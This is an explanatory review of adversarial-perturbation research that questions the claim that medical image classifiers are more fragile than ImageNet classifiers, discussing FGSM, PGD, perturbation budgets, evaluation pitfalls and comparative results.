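# Are medical imaging classifiers unusually fragile to adversarial perturbations?

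## What does it mean for one classifier to be more fragile than another?

A medical image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image such as an X-ray and returns one diagnosis from a fixed list. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Such changes fool classifiers of everyday photographs as well as medical ones, but since 2019 some researchers have held that medical classifiers are more fragile, because smaller changes are enough to fool them.

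The claim that medical classifiers are unusually fragile is different from the fact that they can fail under attack, since other classifiers may fail just as easily. It is also separate from the explanations proposed for the supposed difference, because a real difference between two networks may have nothing to do with medicine.

An ordinary digital image stores each pixel as a brightness level from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Suppose a classifier correctly labels a chest X-ray as free of pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. An attacker then raises or lowers some of the pixels by one level. The image looks the same to a radiologist, but the classifier now reports a pneumothorax. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) attacked a test set of chest X-rays, changing each pixel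 by at most one level (1/255 of the brightness range). Their network's accuracy fell from 94.0% to zero.

### Budgets and attackers

The limit in that example is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the most that any pixel value may change. A budget of 1/255 allows a change of one brightness level, and a budget of 8/255 allows eight. The attacker must keep ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single value. This rule is convenient, but it matches real threats poorly, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They argue that a network that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic rules too.

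Attackers also differ in what they know and are trying to achieve. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the network's parameters and can calculate exactly how its output responds to each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access and has to use a substitute network or the real network's outputs. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong answer chosen in advance. On a task with two classes, such as "pneumothorax" and "no finding", the two are the same because there is only one wrong answer.

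### How the attacks work

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label, and θ is the network's parameters. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel got slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the full budget, up or down, whichever raises the loss more.

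Why should such tiny steps matter? Goodfellow and colleagues give an explanation that needs nothing more than addition. Take a unit that multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results, and let m be the average size of a weight. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight, the sum moves by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a budget of one brightness level can move the sum by about 590 times m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out: if the weights are all about equal, they would typically move it by only about 1.5 times m. That is why a network can shrug off ordinary noise and still collapse under a calculated change no larger than the noise. (Real networks are not single sums, but the argument is that they behave linearly enough for the reasoning to carry over.)

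FGSM takes one step and trusts that the gradient at the starting image is a good guide all the way. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, checks again as it goes. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

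The superscript t is the step number, and α is the step size, usually well below ε. S is the set of allowed perturbations, and Π is the projection that brings the image back inside the set if a step takes it outside. With a per-pixel budget, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and an attacker can rerun it from many such points.

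Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images, and the runs all ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients will do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. FGSM is a weaker test. Carlini and colleagues warn against using it alone, since some networks resist it only because the gradient at the starting image points in a direction that doesn't help the attack.

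### Two ways to measure fragility

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under attack at a stated budget. The measured figure depends on the attack, since a better one might find a failure that PGD missed. It is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, as *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark of robust image models, makes explicit. The alternative is to find each image's minimal perturbation, the smallest budget at which the classifier gets that image wrong, and report the average or median over the test set.

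The two measures are views of one curve. If 30% of test images have a minimal perturbation of 1/255 or less, counting images misclassified from the start as zero, then robust accuracy at 1/255 is 70%. Trouble comes when researchers compare classifiers at one point on the curve. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked copies of one small network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The copies differed in how their makers had trained them. Converted from error rates to robust accuracy, three of the results are:

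| Budget | Standard training | Adversarial training (on attacked images) | Training with a robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 40% | 62% | 57% |
| 4/255 | 1% | 32% | 43% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 8% | 27% |

The adversarially trained network is more robust than the one trained with a robust loss at a perturbation budget of 1/255 but less robust at 4/255 and 8/255, and none of these budgets is the right one for comparing them. Risse and colleagues also prove that for any two separate lists of budgets, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other at every budget on the second.

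The standard-training column matters more for medical imaging because most of the disputed results there concern networks trained only on clean images. The standard network's accuracy is zero at 8/255. Two such networks can both have zero accuracy at that budget but differ a good deal at 1/255 or below, and a comparison at 8/255 alone would miss the difference. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting attack success against budget until it reaches 100%, which deals with both problems. But of 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 that Risse and colleagues checked, 12 gave results for only one budget.

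### How medical classifiers are built

Developers build most medical classifiers from a network designed for ImageNet, a collection of over a million everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. They usually keep the parameters the network learned from those photographs. They replace the final layer, which produced 1,000 scores, with one that produces a score for each class in the medical task, often two. Then they fine-tune the network, meaning they continue training it on medical images. ResNet-50, a network with 50 layers, is a common starting point.

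Three kinds of image recur in the research. A fundus photograph is a colour picture of the retina, from which a classifier can detect diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. A chest X-ray is a greyscale image of the lungs, heart and ribs, which classifiers usually check for a pneumothorax or another chest disease. Dermoscopy produces magnified photographs of skin lesions, which classifiers usually use to tell melanoma from a harmless mole.

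### Where the question came from

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-50 separately for each of three types of medical image. Accuracy on clean images was 91.0% for fundus photographs, 94.9% for chest X-rays and 87.6% for dermoscopy. A white-box PGD attack with 20 steps and a budget of 0.02 reduced accuracy to 0% for all three.

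They went on to argue that medicine "may be uniquely susceptible" to such attacks, partly because of the money involved. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, fraud is already common, and an insurer might one day require an algorithm to confirm a diagnosis before paying. A dishonest dermatologist could then perturb photographs so that the algorithm always approved surgery. Their other reasons are technical in a broad sense. Specialists often disagree about the true diagnosis, which makes tampering with a borderline image hard to catch. Clinics take images in standard positions and lighting, so an attack does not have to work from different angles. Many systems start from the same few ImageNet networks, so an attack built on one may work on another. Hospital software is also slow and expensive to update.

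These are reasons to expect attackers, or to expect attacks to go unnoticed and unrepaired. None of them implies that a smaller perturbation can fool a medical network, and the experiments could not have tested that because they included no classifier of everyday photographs for comparison.

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) wrote a follow-up article for medical and policy readers, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, which focused more on billing and incentives. They noted that researchers had found adversarial examples for virtually every class of machine-learning algorithm, and called them "not a problem specific to medicine". In the accompanying *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, Finlayson (2019) described attacks on imaging systems as still hypothetical, because no insurer or regulator seemed to be using image classifiers for approvals.

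The claim about perturbation size came from Ma and colleagues, and later papers have repeated it as a finding. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) write in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* that several works have shown medical images can suffer more severe attacks than natural images, such as everyday photographs. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) repeats the claim and the proposed causes.

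### What a fair comparison must match

To test the claim, a researcher would attack a medical classifier and a natural-image classifier and see which fails first. The result is evidence about medical imaging only if the two cases match in other respects: the type and strength of the attack, the number of classes, the image size and pixel scaling, the architecture, the size of the training set, and the clean accuracy. Matching all of these is hard, and researchers who leave one unmatched should at least state which classifier the mismatch makes look more fragile.

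A difference in the attack alone can produce a large gap in accuracy. Finlayson and colleagues' white-box attack reduced their dermoscopy network's accuracy to 0%, while perturbations computed on a separately trained copy reduced it only to 37.9%. The task, architecture and budget were the same, and only the attacker's knowledge of the network differed. Comparisons also need to account for the number of attack steps and the choice between FGSM and PGD.

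The effect of the number of classes depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attacker on ImageNet needs to reach only the nearest of 999 wrong labels, so extra classes tend to make the attack easier. A targeted attacker has to make one chosen label outscore all 999 others, which is harder. A comparison between an untargeted result on a two-class medical task and a targeted result on ImageNet is therefore biased towards finding the medical network more fragile.

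Image size matters because of the εmn argument. A 224 by 224 colour image has 49 times as many values as a 32 by 32 image from CIFAR-10, and an attacker with the same budget per value can change all of them. The effect may grow by less than 49 times, since networks for larger images may well have smaller weights. Pixel scaling can also double or halve a budget by accident. Many networks receive pixel values rescaled to run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, and on that wider scale a change of 1/255 is half a brightness level. The 0.02 used in the 2018 experiments is about five levels on the 0 to 1 scale and two and a half on the −1 to 1 scale. Goodfellow and colleagues explicitly accounted for scaling in their best-known example, on ImageNet. Its ε of 0.007 would be nearly two levels on the 0 to 1 scale but was one level after the network's rescaling.

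Architecture and training data have to match because either could produce a difference in fragility unrelated to what the images show. The training method has to match as well. The CIFAR-10 results above came from a single architecture and dataset, yet robust accuracy at 4/255 ranged from 1% to 43% depending on the training method. Medical datasets are often small and imbalanced, which Dong and colleagues say adds to the risk of overfitting and adversarial manipulation. If a network trained on 20,000 skin photographs proves more fragile than one trained on a million everyday photographs, the next step is to test a network trained on 20,000 everyday photographs.

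A classifier's robust accuracy normally can't exceed its accuracy on clean images, because an image it got wrong before the attack counts as a failure. Researchers can account for this by attacking only the images that each classifier initially gets right, though Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether they require this. Accuracy can also overstate how well a medical classifier performs when most test images belong to one class. In a control experiment, Finlayson and colleagues pasted patches from real X-rays onto their chest images. The network's accuracy was still 92.1%, but its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, fell to 0.539, where 0.5 is random guessing. Despite its high accuracy, the network had little diagnostic ability left for an attack to remove.

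Comparisons between datasets cannot control for how far apart the classes lie. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest per-pixel change that would turn an image into another image from the same dataset with a different label. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.88 for handwritten digits, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for German traffic signs. It is therefore reasonable to expect a classifier to withstand a perturbation budget (ε) of 0.3 on the digits, but impossible for it to do so on the signs. All three distances are far above one brightness level (1/255), so they would not explain a network's failure at that level, but they do mean that the same ε is not equally small for every dataset.

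## What did the study that started the argument find?

Finlayson and colleagues had attacked three medical networks but had not attacked a network for everyday photographs for comparison. Ma and colleagues used the same three tasks to ask whether medical images are easier to attack than natural ones. They posted the study as a preprint in 2019, and the journal *Pattern Recognition* published a revised version in February 2021. The two versions differ in their chest X-ray results and in their explanations for the fragility.

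### Three networks and four attacks

Each main task had two classes. The fundus network separated moderate or worse diabetic retinopathy, which calls for a referral, from milder disease and healthy eyes. The chest X-ray network separated pneumothorax from normal, and the dermoscopy network separated malignant lesions from benign ones. The training sets held 75,397 fundus photographs, 53,219 X-rays and 18,438 dermoscopy images, and the test sets held 10,644, 8,383 and only 533, respectively.

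For each task, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet for 200 passes through the data, adding a layer of 128 units before the two-class output. They trained only on clean images, which they randomly rotated, shifted and flipped. They cropped every image to 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks, so image size should not explain a difference from ImageNet, though it could explain one from CIFAR-10.

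All four attacks were white-box and untargeted. The first version of the study describes them as targeted at the opposite diagnosis, which is equivalent when there are only two classes. Two of the attacks were FGSM and PGD. The third, the basic iterative method (BIM), repeats FGSM in small steps. Ma and colleagues ran BIM for 40 steps of ε/40, so a pixel can change by the full ε only if every step moves it in the same direction. They ran PGD for 20 steps of ε/10, which add up to 2ε, so a pixel can reverse direction in some steps and still change by the full ε.

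The fourth attack, named CW after Carlini and Wagner, moves through the image in the same way as PGD but has a different goal. Instead of the loss, it works on the raw scores z that the network gives each class before turning them into probabilities. It tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\hat f(x) = \max\big(z_y(x) - z_t(x),\; -\kappa\big)$$

Here y is the correct class and t is the wrong one. The difference becomes negative once the wrong class has the higher score, and the constant κ sets the lead at which the attack stops widening the gap.

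### Accuracy under attack

Ma and colleagues varied the budget from 0.2/255 to 5/255. They defined the difficulty of an attack as the smallest budget at which nearly all attempts succeed, giving 99% as an example. BIM, PGD and CW reached that point on all three tasks before the budget got to 1/255. These are the accuracies at 1/255 in the first version:

| Attack | Fundus | Chest X-ray | Dermoscopy |
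|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.03% | 94.89% | 87.62% |
| FGSM | 1.15% | 18.68% | 29.98% |
| BIM | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.21% |
| PGD | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.43% |
| CW | 0.04% | 0.64% | 0.21% |

In the revised version, the chest X-ray network starts from 94.0% instead of 94.9%, and PGD again reduces it to zero.

The dermoscopy figures are based on very few images. The network classified 467 of the 533 test images correctly. Ma and colleagues evidently attacked only those 467, because the percentages under attack match whole numbers of images out of 467. The 0.43% left by PGD is two images and the 0.21% left by BIM is one, so the difference doesn't show which attack is stronger.

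FGSM, a single-step attack, leaves 1% accuracy on fundus photographs and 30% on dermoscopy, so the three networks do not respond alike to it. The stronger attacks reduce all three to zero or near-zero accuracy at this perturbation budget, so any ranking of the networks would require testing budgets below one brightness level.

Budgets that small are useful for comparing networks but are a poor model of an actual attack. Saving the altered image to an ordinary file rounds away any change smaller than half a brightness level, so an attacker working at 0.3/255 would have to feed unrounded numbers straight into the network. Ma and colleagues also rescaled their images to run from −1 to 1, and it is unclear whether their budgets apply to the rescaled values. If so, 1/255 is only half a brightness level, and the networks would be more fragile than the stated budgets suggest.

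### More classes

The first version of the study proposed that medical networks might be easy to fool partly because they choose among so few diagnoses, since a targeted attack is easier when there are fewer classes. This cause would have nothing to do with how the images look.

In the revised version, Ma and colleagues tested whether having a small number of classes made chest X-ray networks fragile. They trained networks with two, three and four classes and attacked each with a perturbation of 0.3/255. Accuracy under PGD fell slightly as classes were added, from 0.56% to 0.30% to 0.08%, when it should have risen if having few classes caused the fragility.

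This evidence is weaker than it looks. Clean accuracy also fell as the number of classes grew, so the networks with more classes were worse to begin with, and a less confident network may be easier to push into a wrong answer. The attacks were also untargeted, so each extra class added another wrong answer that would count as a success. All three results lie within half a percentage point of each other, just above zero. A smaller perturbation budget, such as one that left the two-class network at 50% accuracy, would have been a better test. The experiment does show that a four-class chest X-ray network can fall to near-zero accuracy under a change of less than a third of a brightness level.

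### How good were the networks?

On clean images, the revised chest X-ray network has an accuracy of 94% but an AUC of only 61%. AUC, also called AUROC, measures how well a network ranks diseased images above healthy ones, and guessing scores 50%. The network therefore seems to have learned very little about pneumothorax.

Class imbalance can produce that combination. ChestX-ray14, the public collection that Finlayson and colleagues used for this task, has 5,302 images labelled pneumothorax and 60,361 labelled normal, according to *Searching for Pneumothorax in Half a Million Chest X-Ray Images* (2020). On that mix, a program that always answered "normal" would be right 92% of the time, only two points below an accuracy of 94%.

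But the 61% may not mean what an AUC usually means. A ROC curve plots a network's sensitivity, the share of diseased images it flags, against its false alarms, the share of healthy images it flags. Each point on the curve belongs to a different threshold for calling an image diseased. As Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, points out, a yes-or-no answer allows only one threshold, and the resulting AUC can mislead. The curve then has a single corner, joined by straight lines to the two ends of the plot, and the area under it is

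$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity})$$

where specificity is the share of healthy images that the network clears. This number ignores how confident the network was. A diseased image that just misses the threshold counts the same as one the network thought was certainly healthy.

Ma and colleagues do not state which method they used, but their dermoscopy results make it possible to work out. Suppose that the 533 test images were 135 malignant and 398 benign, and that the network got 82 and 385 of them right. That gives the 467 correct answers behind the reported accuracy. The yes-or-no formula then reproduces every dermoscopy AUC in the first version, with the attacked rows counting only the 467 images:

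| Attack | Malignant, correct | Benign, correct | AUC by the formula | Reported AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 of 135 | 385 of 398 | 78.74% | 78.74% |
| FGSM | 5 of 82 | 135 of 385 | 20.58% | 20.58% |
| PGD | 1 of 82 | 1 of 385 | 0.74% | 0.74% |
| BIM and CW | 0 of 82 | 1 of 385 | 0.13% | 0.13% |

The counts are a reconstruction, but agreement to two decimal places in every row is unlikely to be a coincidence. They also imply that the dermoscopy network, which was 87.6% accurate, missed 53 of 135 malignant lesions before any attack.

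Finlayson and colleagues' results provide a second check. Their three networks had the same accuracies on clean images, to one decimal place, as those in Ma and colleagues' first version. Their AUCs were much higher than these accuracies, at 91.0% against 81.9% for fundus photographs, 93.7% against 73.9% for chest X-rays and 85.8% against 78.7% for dermoscopy. The gap is widest for chest X-rays, where the default threshold is likely to understate performance the most, because a network trained mainly on normal images gives few images a high enough score to count as pneumothorax.

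If Ma and colleagues calculated the 61% in the same way, sensitivity and specificity add up to about 122%. Presumably, nearly all the test images are healthy, so an accuracy of 94% requires a specificity close to 100%, which leaves a sensitivity of about 22%. With 8% of images showing a pneumothorax, those rates give an accuracy of 93.8%. On this reading, the network missed nearly four in five pneumothoraces at its default threshold. It may still have ranked the images well, as Finlayson and colleagues' network did, in which case a lower threshold would have caught many more.

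So the AUC of 61% is good evidence that nobody would want to use the network as it stood, but not that it was close to guessing. Problems with the data may partly explain the low score. The code repository for the 2018 experiments, *adversarial medicine*, includes a warning about "big problems in these datasets" and advice against trusting them for more than proofs of concept.

This changes what the fall from 94% to 0% under attack means. If the reconstruction is right, about 98 of every 100 X-rays that the network classified correctly were healthy ones, so the result is almost entirely about turning "normal" into "pneumothorax". It provides little evidence about whether an attack could hide a pneumothorax that the network had found, which may be the more dangerous error for a patient.

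The networks' weak diagnostic performance does not explain away their fragility, though. A network that ignored the image and always answered "normal" would be impossible to attack, since no change to the pixels would alter its answer. This network leaned heavily towards "normal", yet changes of one brightness level or less changed its answer on every healthy X-ray it had cleared. The performance of the fundus network, which had a yes-or-no AUC of 82%, fell just as far. Weak diagnosis is still a reason to doubt that these networks represent medical classifiers in general.

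### From three networks to a claim about medical images

Ma and colleagues concluded that "less perturbation is required to craft a successful attack" on medical images than on natural ones. In their own experiment on medical images, strong attacks generally succeeded with perturbations below 1/255. For natural images, they cited earlier papers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which reported that targeted attacks often need more than 8/255. They did not report how accurate a classifier of everyday photographs was under their own four attacks.

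Ma and colleagues word their claim more strongly in some places than in others. In the abstract of the first version, they write that medical networks "can be more vulnerable", which would be almost satisfied by the existence of a few fragile medical networks. In the body of the paper, they describe attacking medical images as "much easier". In the highlights of the journal version, they state without qualification that medical networks are easier to attack than non-medical ones. Three networks, all built from one architecture, are a narrow basis for that claim.

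The first version gives three reasons for the difference:

- Medical tasks have few classes.
- Some medical images have complex biological textures, and these create large regions where a small change to the pixels has a strong effect on the output.
- Networks designed for ImageNet are overparameterized for medical tasks, meaning that they have far more adjustable parameters than the tasks need.

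Ma and colleagues consider the last of these the most important. They argue that an oversized network on a simple task produces a sharp input loss surface, so an attacker can raise the loss steeply by changing the image only a little. In this account, network size causes fragility by making the loss surface sharper, although later papers sometimes list sharpness as a separate cause.

The journal version's highlights keep textures and oversized networks as explanations but omit the number of classes. Its conclusion also drops the phrase that blamed the characteristics of medical classification tasks. This is consistent with the experiment using two, three and four classes, where the effect was the opposite of what the class-number explanation predicted. But the comparison still has a gap, because a two-class medical task and ImageNet differ in the number of classes, which affects targeted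 attacks on ImageNet whether or not it helps explain the chest X-ray results.

### How the claim spread

Later authors have mostly cited the conclusion without the comparison behind it. *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wasserman, 2022) opens by stating that medical image classifiers are especially susceptible to adversarial examples, and credits Ma and colleagues with finding them more vulnerable than natural-image models. Wasserman then used PGD to attack networks for the same three kinds of image, and the results fit that claim poorly. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 for skin lesions fell to 0% at a budget of 0.01, while one for chest X-rays was still 80.5% accurate at 0.32. If the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.32 would allow changes of more than 80 brightness levels, and it would be very surprising for an ordinary network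 to stay that accurate. A different pixel scale or an ineffective attack seems more likely than real robustness. Either way, the experiment included no natural-image network, so it could not confirm that medical classifiers are more vulnerable.

By 2025, papers were citing the claim as background knowledge. *LatAtk*, which proposes a new attack aimed at the diseased areas of medical images, says Ma and colleagues "demonstrated" that medical images need smaller perturbations, and uses this to help justify attacks designed specifically for medicine. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* says they found medical images "significantly more vulnerable", a phrase that could easily suggest a statistical test. Its own experiments alter people's answers to a health survey, not images, and a program uses those answers to predict whether each person will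 die within four years.

Two papers from spring 2026 repeat the claim. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026), a review, describes medical systems as substantially less stable than models of natural images. It cites accuracy figures from earlier attacks and reports no experiment of its own, so it adds no new evidence.

The second paper, Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem's *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* (2026), cites a survey by Dong and colleagues for the view that medical images "might be even more susceptible" than natural ones. The claim is qualified again, but Hasan and colleagues attribute the difference to the standardized way clinics take medical images and to the overlap between foreground and background. Ma and colleagues gave neither reason, so the belief that medical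 images are more fragile has persisted without agreement about why.

Hasan and colleagues trained networks on 27,558 microscope images to detect malaria, then ran new attacks on versions small enough for a mobile device. These included MobileNetV3, a compact network designed for phones, and a Swin-Tiny transformer whose parameters they had compressed to 8-bit integers. Both held up against single-step attacks but fell to 0% accuracy under PGD. This extends the evidence that medical classifiers fail under a strong white-box attack to malaria microscopy and a newer kind of network. The experiment included no classifier of everyday photographs, so it doesn't show whether medical images make a classifier fail under smaller perturbations.

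## Do ordinary ImageNet classifiers survive the perturbations that break medical ones?

In their comparison, Ma and colleagues say that attacks on natural images require a perturbation of more than 8/255. They base this on a single published figure, which they cite from *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016).

### Where the 8/255 comes from

That paper is mostly about whether adversarial images still work after someone prints them and photographs the page with a phone, but the cited figure comes from a purely digital experiment done before the printing. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a widely used ImageNet network, on all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, with budgets from 2/255 to 128/255. The figure therefore has no results at or below 1/255, the budget at which the medical networks' accuracy had already fallen to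 about zero. It also has no results for CIFAR-10, although Ma and colleagues cite it for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

The figure compares FGSM, the basic iterative method (which repeats FGSM) and an attack that steps repeatedly towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Both iterative attacks changed each pixel by one brightness level per step, and the number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε counted in brightness levels. That gives two or three steps at 2/255, 10 at 8/255 and 20 at 16/255. Ma and colleagues used 20 or 40 steps for their iterative attacks at every ε.

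FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, according to the text beside the figure. For the iterative attacks, exact numbers are in a companion paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), which used the same settings on an Inception v3 with standard training:

| Budget | Accuracy, basic iterative (untargeted) | Accuracy, least-likely class (targeted) |
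|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| 2/255 | 31.4% | 23.3% |
| 4/255 | 28.1% | 5.5% |
| 8/255 | 26.4% | 1.8% |
| 16/255 | 25.9% | 0.7% |

The last column gives some support for the 8/255 reading. Ma and colleagues give 99% of images misclassified as an example of when an attack "generally succeeds", and by that standard the least-likely-class attack succeeds somewhere between 8/255 and 16/255. But in the same column, accuracy has already fallen from 78% to 23% at 2/255, after two or three steps, so most of the loss occurs well before 8/255.

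The table also suggests that the untargeted attack was weak. It counts any misclassified image as a failure, whether or not the network gives the target label, so a good untargeted attack should do at least as well as a targeted one. But at 16/255 the untargeted attack leaves a quarter of the images correctly classified, while the targeted attack leaves fewer than one in a hundred. The untargeted attack must have missed many perturbations that would have worked. These results are therefore better evidence of how well two early attacks performed than of how much perturbation an ImageNet network can withstand.

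Stronger attacks on the same architecture were already in print. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced the attack that Ma and colleagues adapted as their fourth. They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images that Inception v3 had classified correctly, and it succeeded on every one. The average change it needed, taken as the largest change to any pixel value, was 0.004 without a target, 0.006 for an average target and 0.01 for the hardest targets. On a scale from 0 to 1, these are about 1, 1.5 and 2.6 brightness levels. (The paper also remarks that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel is enough to produce any label, which is a little stronger than its own averages support.)

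Carlini and Wagner also ran an iterative gradient sign attack with a fixed step of 1/256, almost the same step that Kurakin and colleagues used. Counting only successful attacks, it needed a perturbation of about 1 level when any wrong answer would do, but 7.7 levels for the hardest targets. So a requirement of roughly 8/255 appears again here, for an older attack with coarse steps and the most difficult target.

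These figures are averages, while Ma and colleagues measured the perturbation budget at which nearly all attacks succeed, which will be higher than the average. Still, an average of one brightness level is very hard to reconcile with a typical requirement of more than eight.

### Choosing a target among 1,000 classes

The effect of the target follows from how a classifier picks its answer. Let z_y be the network's score for the correct class and z_j its score for some wrong class j. Over a small enough region the scores change almost linearly with the pixels, so the budget needed to bring class j level with the correct class is roughly

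$$\varepsilon_j \approx \frac{z_y(x) - z_j(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x \big(z_y(x) - z_j(x)\big) \rVert_1}$$

The numerator is the correct class's lead over class j. The denominator adds up, over all pixel values, how quickly that lead shrinks as each value moves in the worst direction. An untargeted attack needs only the smallest ε_j, while a targeted attack needs the ε_j of its chosen class. The least-likely class has the lowest score, so the correct class's lead over it is the largest.

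Kurakin and colleagues chose that target to produce more interesting mistakes, such as a dog classified as an aeroplane, rather than to measure robustness. Without a target, an attack on an ImageNet classifier may only change the predicted label from one breed of sled dog to another.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, measured how the target class affects the size of the perturbation on 100 ImageNet images. In their attack on a ResNet-50, the largest change to any pixel averaged 2.6 levels when the target was the most probable wrong class, 6.4 for a random class and 7.9 for the least likely class. For MobileNet, a smaller network, the averages were 1.5, 4.6 and 6.4, so the choice of target alone can triple or quadruple the perturbation.

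They also ran an iterative version of FGSM with 50 steps, which helps explain the older results. The attack needed an average of 2.8 levels to make Inception v3 predict the least-likely class. The smallest budget Weng and colleagues tried was about 2.6 levels, so the attack must have succeeded on most of the images at or near the bottom of their range. With enough steps, even the hardest target seems to need far less than 8/255.

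A two-class medical task offers no such choice of target, so Ma and colleagues compared the easiest error to cause on one side with nearly the hardest on the other.

### Do extra classes protect a network?

Evidence from untargeted attacks suggests that having many classes, as ImageNet does with its 1,000, makes a network easier to fool. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) trained networks on growing subsets of three datasets (handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10) and found that networks with more classes were more vulnerable on all three. Each added class also brought extra training images, which confounds the result, but *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) kept the total at 10,000 images and found the same trend under FGSM.

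*Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) controls for the possibility that more classes reduce robustness simply by allowing more wrong answers. Each of its CIFAR-10 networks had to separate one chosen class from the other nine, but those nine shared a single label in some networks and had up to nine separate labels in others. An attack counted only if it moved an image into or out of the chosen class. Over 20 repetitions with the classes in random order, robust accuracy still fell as the number of labels grew. Reducing the number of labels from ten to six made little difference, but reducing it to four or two made the networks considerably more robust.

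*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) provides theoretical support for this. Assuming that images come from a smooth generating function and that all classes are equally common, it proves a lower bound on the share of images for which small perturbations can fool a classifier. The bound applies to any classifier and rises with the number of classes. Classes in chest X-ray data are far from equally common, so the theorem is only a loose guide there.

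Ma and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own networks with two, three and four diagnoses, and they observe that ImageNet is generally harder to defend than datasets with fewer classes. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that ImageNet is much harder to attack. In a fair, untargeted comparison, ImageNet's larger number of classes should make its network look more fragile than the medical one.

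### Standard networks at one brightness level and below

For comparison, Ma and colleagues needed an untargeted attack on standardly trained ImageNet networks at budgets of 1/255 or less. Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) ran one in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*. They mainly wanted to know whether two newer designs, the vision transformer (ViT) and the MLP-Mixer, resist attack better than convolutional networks such as ResNet-50. Convolutional networks detect the same local patterns everywhere in an image. A ViT cuts the image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other, while an MLP-Mixer mixes information between patches with simpler layers.

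Benz and colleagues used PGD with 20 steps, the same number as Ma and colleagues, on images from a 2017 competition whose labels match ImageNet's. Their ResNet-50 was 93.0% accurate on these images before the attack, close to the chest X-ray network's 94.0%, and both networks took images of the same size. Benz and colleagues report the share of images that end up wrong, including those wrong from the start, so robust accuracy is 100% minus that share. The medical rows below come from the revised version of Ma and colleagues' study, and a dash marks a perturbation budget for which neither study tabulates a result.

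| Network | Attack | 0.1/255 | 0.3/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | PGD, 20 steps | 64.2% | 13.7% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | PGD, 20 steps | 53.9% | 10.0% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | PGD, 20 steps | 77.4% | 36.4% | 13.5% | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, Mixer-L/16 | PGD, 20 steps | 58.9% | 32.7% | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| Chest X-ray, ResNet-50 | PGD, 20 steps | – | 0.56% | – | 0.00% |
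| Fundus, ResNet-50 | PGD, 20 steps | – | – | – | 0.00% |
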